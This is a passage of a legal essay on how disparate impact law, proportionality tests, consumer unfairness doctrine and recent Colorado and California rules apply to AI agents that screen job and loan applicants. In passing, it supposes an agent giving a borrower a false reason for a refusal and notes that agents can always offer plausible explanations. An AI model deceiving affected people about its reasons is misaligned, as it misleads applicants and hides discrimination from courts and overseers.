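In his 2021 essay *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, the law professor Michael Selmi argued that courts could already handle discrimination by algorithms with disparate impact law. He thought critics compared algorithms with an ideal instead of with the people they replace. Interviewers who ask whatever comes to mind predict performance badly and tend to favour people like themselves. Selmi cited studies in which algorithms discriminated less than traditional mortgage lenders and judges setting bail.

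He also argued that biased records need not produce a biased model. If a prejudiced manager hires Black applicants only when they are much better than white applicants, the Black workers in the records will perform better on average. A model trained on those records may then favour Black applicants. This works only if performance is measured fairly. If the same manager also writes the ratings, the records will hide the difference.

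Selmi's main legal argument is that an employer should lose if it relies on a model that nobody can explain. Barocas and Selbst feared that an employer could win by showing that its model predicts well. Selmi called this a "trust us" defence and found no case in which a court had accepted one. He argued that if courts did, the employer's burden of proof would mean nothing, and challengers could never propose an alternative to a model they could not examine.

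Selmi wrote before employers could delegate hiring to language-model agents, and these agents weaken this argument. An agent can always supply a plausible reason, so the employer never has to say "trust us". A judge would need a way to find out whether that reason is true, so the rule relies on removing evidence rather than reading explanations.

Selmi pointed out that the Supreme Court rejected significant correlations in *Albemarle*, and that a practice an employer prefers may not be one it needs. But he accepted that a significant correlation with a valid measure of performance would probably satisfy Title VII, provided the firm could identify the quality that separates the people it chooses from the rest. He thought an employer worried about turnover might be able to justify using commuting distance itself.

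He sets a stricter standard for the comparison with alternatives. If a lender finds that people with many Facebook friends repay more often, and members of a protected group are more often on Instagram, he would require the lender to show that Facebook predicts repayment better than Instagram does.

The strongest reason to use the three-step structure for agents is that it doesn't depend on the kind of evidence or decision. Lawyers have applied it to diplomas, running tests, credit scores and supervisors' discretion. A lender could run the same trial with default as the outcome, and a landlord could use unpaid rent. A rule written for one technology would need rewriting with each new one. But the structure doesn't give anyone the right to sue. A credit card applicant might win every step of the argument and still lose the case if a court agrees with the CFPB that federal credit law doesn't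 cover disparate impact.

### Arbitrary evidence that harms no protected group

Suppose an agent marks down everyone who went to a particular college because a few of its graduates in the records did badly. If the college's graduates come equally from both groups, the impact ratio does not change, so the employer does not have to justify the evidence.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single employer wrongs nobody by using an arbitrary criterion, which they define as one that serves the employer's own aims badly. An applicant who complains about the criterion is in effect claiming that the employer owes them a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does.

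They think the position changes when many employers use the same system. When they wrote, more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screener. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has a 0.03% chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same agent and it treats a file the same way each time, the chance is 20%, even though each employer is as accurate as before.

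Buying agents from different vendors may not prevent shared flaws. Creel and Hellman point to models that competed to recognise images from one large public collection. Many of them had the same flaws because they had learned from the same pictures. Agents from different vendors may likewise run on the same few language models.

On one view, shutting a person out of most of an industry needs a justification, and arbitrary evidence doesn't provide one. Even accurate evidence may not be enough when the exclusion is wide. Neither a three-step test nor the usual measures of fairness between groups would detect the problem.

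They propose that employers choose at random among equally accurate models for each decision. If ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, several such models might each miss a different one. Choosing at random means no qualified applicant is rejected every time, and employers lose no accuracy. A person might object to a lottery over their career, but applicants would still get through only if one of the accurate models selected them.

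Randomising conflicts with the search for less discriminatory alternatives, which ends with a single best model. If every employer searched well, they might all adopt the same model. A regulator could reconcile the two by letting firms choose at random among models whose disparities are close to the smallest found. It could also require firms with a large share of an industry's hiring to show that each kind of evidence predicts the outcome, whether or not that evidence causes a disparity. Disparate impact law includes neither of these steps.

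### A lenient standard, missing notice and missing data

Proof within each group is the most important part of the rule, and federal law may not require it. Under the Justice Department's 2026 reading, a practice only has to be rational or helpful. Career gaps, which the rule bars as evidence, would pass because workers without them stayed slightly more often overall. A state could set a higher standard. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights accepts a criterion as job related only if the firm can show that it is linked to doing the job well and that it measures the person's fitness for that particular job. Distance might fail there, since it is not obvious that living nearby measures fitness for a job. But Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) quotes the state's assurance that its rules "do not create additional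 liability", so New Jersey courts may read them less strictly than the wording allows.

The rule for agents also sets no minimum for how much difference a kind of evidence must make within each group, and a regulator that wanted predictable results would have to choose one.

Selmi admits that most applicants never learn how an employer judged them. His point is that private employers can therefore adjust their models with little fear of being sued, but they can also keep bad ones. He doesn't consider trade secrets an obstacle, since judges can restrict who sees a vendor's material, but this helps only people who already suspect enough to sue. Testing before deployment relies less on people becoming suspicious, but an employer that knows nobody will check may skip the test or do it badly. This is the main reason to involve an independent auditor.

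The trial also requires data on which group each person belongs to. Employers can ask, though some applicants will decline, and federal agencies are trying to collect less of this information. An auditor could instead estimate group membership from names and addresses, but random errors in those estimates make a disparity look smaller. Under the original 10-mile rule, the true impact ratio is 0.67. If a quarter of the people in each group have the wrong label, the measured rates are 69% and 56%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, so the employer would appear to meet the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows roughly how often the labels are wrong can correct for this.

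### Banned inputs

Lawmakers could simply forbid certain evidence. Selmi says excluding suspect data is probably the easiest way to reduce bias, and that developers commonly leave out race and sex and often addresses and arrest records. Such a ban is easy to enforce on an agent in one respect, because its owner can block address searches and check the log.

The ban is harder to enforce against inference, because an agent that cannot see Ruth's address may be able to infer it from the names of her school and her last employer. The ban also discards useful information. Banning journeys as evidence would lower the employer's retention from 80% to 72.5%, while the limited rule kept it at 80% and still let through three quarters of group B. No list can cover everything an agent might find in free text or on the web. Banning makes most sense for evidence that a trial has already shown to be a proxy,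 like the career gaps.

### Proportionality in Europe and Britain

European Union law allows a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group only if it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires the practice to be a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The firm has to prove that its practice meets the test. In effect, it also has to address alternatives, because a practice is hard to call necessary when a milder one would do.

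Judges can also weigh the firm's gain against the harm. Suppose the employer had no information on shifts or work histories and could find no alternative to using distance. An American court that accepted the prediction would have to uphold the rule, unless it read necessity strictly. A British tribunal could accept the prediction and still find that avoiding some resignations did not justify turning away 120 reliable people from group B.

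In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. People rejected by an AI agent could use the same argument when nobody can trace its choices to particular evidence.

Developers can't predict how a judge applying proportionality will weigh two such different things. The rule for agents could use the same weighing but make it more predictable by requiring the employer to state the expected gain in money and the number of reliable people it would turn away.

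### Unfairness in consumer law

American consumer law has a version of this balancing in its federal ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) apply this test to lending models. They argue that discrimination is hard for consumers to reasonably avoid, since people cannot change their race and rarely know what a model has done.

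They trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three datasets and compared which ones would qualify under each doctrine as a replacement for a lender's model. For disparate impact, they let a replacement lose up to two percentage points of accuracy, a tolerance some lenders use. For unfairness, they required disparity to fall by between one and four points for each point of accuracy lost.

Different models qualified under the two doctrines, disparate impact and unfairness. On German credit data, some models nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5 points of accuracy, and they would qualify only under unfairness. On income data, another model lost less than one point of accuracy but reduced the racial gap by only 0.75 points. It would qualify under lenient versions of disparate impact but under no version of unfairness.

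The commuting example shows the same difference. If the shift questions kept 390 workers instead of 400, accuracy would fall from 65% to 62.5%, which is more than a two-point tolerance allows. But the gap between the groups would shrink from 25 points to 11, which is more than five points for each point of accuracy lost. Judged by unfairness, the questions would be the better choice even at the strictest exchange rate.

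Gillis and colleagues chose these exchange rates for illustration, and no regulator has set any. They also counted only accuracy as a benefit. If a court counted all the savings from automating decisions, almost any model would pass the test.

The federal agencies have largely abandoned this use of the law. The FTC brought its first unfairness case over discrimination in 2022, against a car dealer. The CFPB tried to add discrimination to its examination manual the same year, but a court struck that down in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. Every state has a similar statute, though seven exempt most lenders and 21 exempt insurers. These laws protect consumers, so a job applicant may not be able to use them. If an agent gives a borrower a false reason for a refusal, the ban on deception might be more useful, because the lender could be liable for misleading the borrower even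 if its model treated both groups alike.

### Notice, explanation and human review

Colorado first tried to regulate discrimination by AI directly, with a 2024 law that would have required firms to take steps to prevent it. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 to replace the 2024 law. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

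The new law covers automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions about work, credit, housing, insurance and similar goods. Firms must tell people that they use such a system. Within 30 days of a rejection, they must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. On request, a person can learn the system's name and version and the categories and sources of personal data it used. The person can also correct wrong facts and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output.

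This would help Ruth. She would learn that the agent had used address data from the web, and a reviewer could notice that she once kept a distant job. If the agent had found another woman's address, Ruth could correct it. But the right to correct facts does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she could not make the employer change its estimate that she would quit.

A reviewer who reads files one at a time also cannot see that half of group B fails, because each distant applicant does live far away and each rejection looks reasonable. The law requires records that show compliance, such as version numbers and changes, but not pass rates by group. Only the attorney general can enforce its new duties, and until 2030 firms will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first.

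The law leaves existing discrimination law in place, and using an automated system is not a defence to a discrimination claim. A rejected applicant could therefore use the notice to identify the system and then bring an ordinary disparate impact claim, if Colorado's courts accept one. The two designs work better together, because people need the notice to know whom to challenge and a trial by group to know whether they have grounds to do so.

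California's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since 1 October 2025, do more to encourage testing. Employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). With the original files, a challenger's expert could rerun an agent with one kind of evidence removed. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) noted that evidence of testing for bias is relevant to a claim or a defence. An employer that finds a disparity and ignores it has created evidence against itself, but the absence of testing is also relevant, so an employer cannot count on being safer by not testing.
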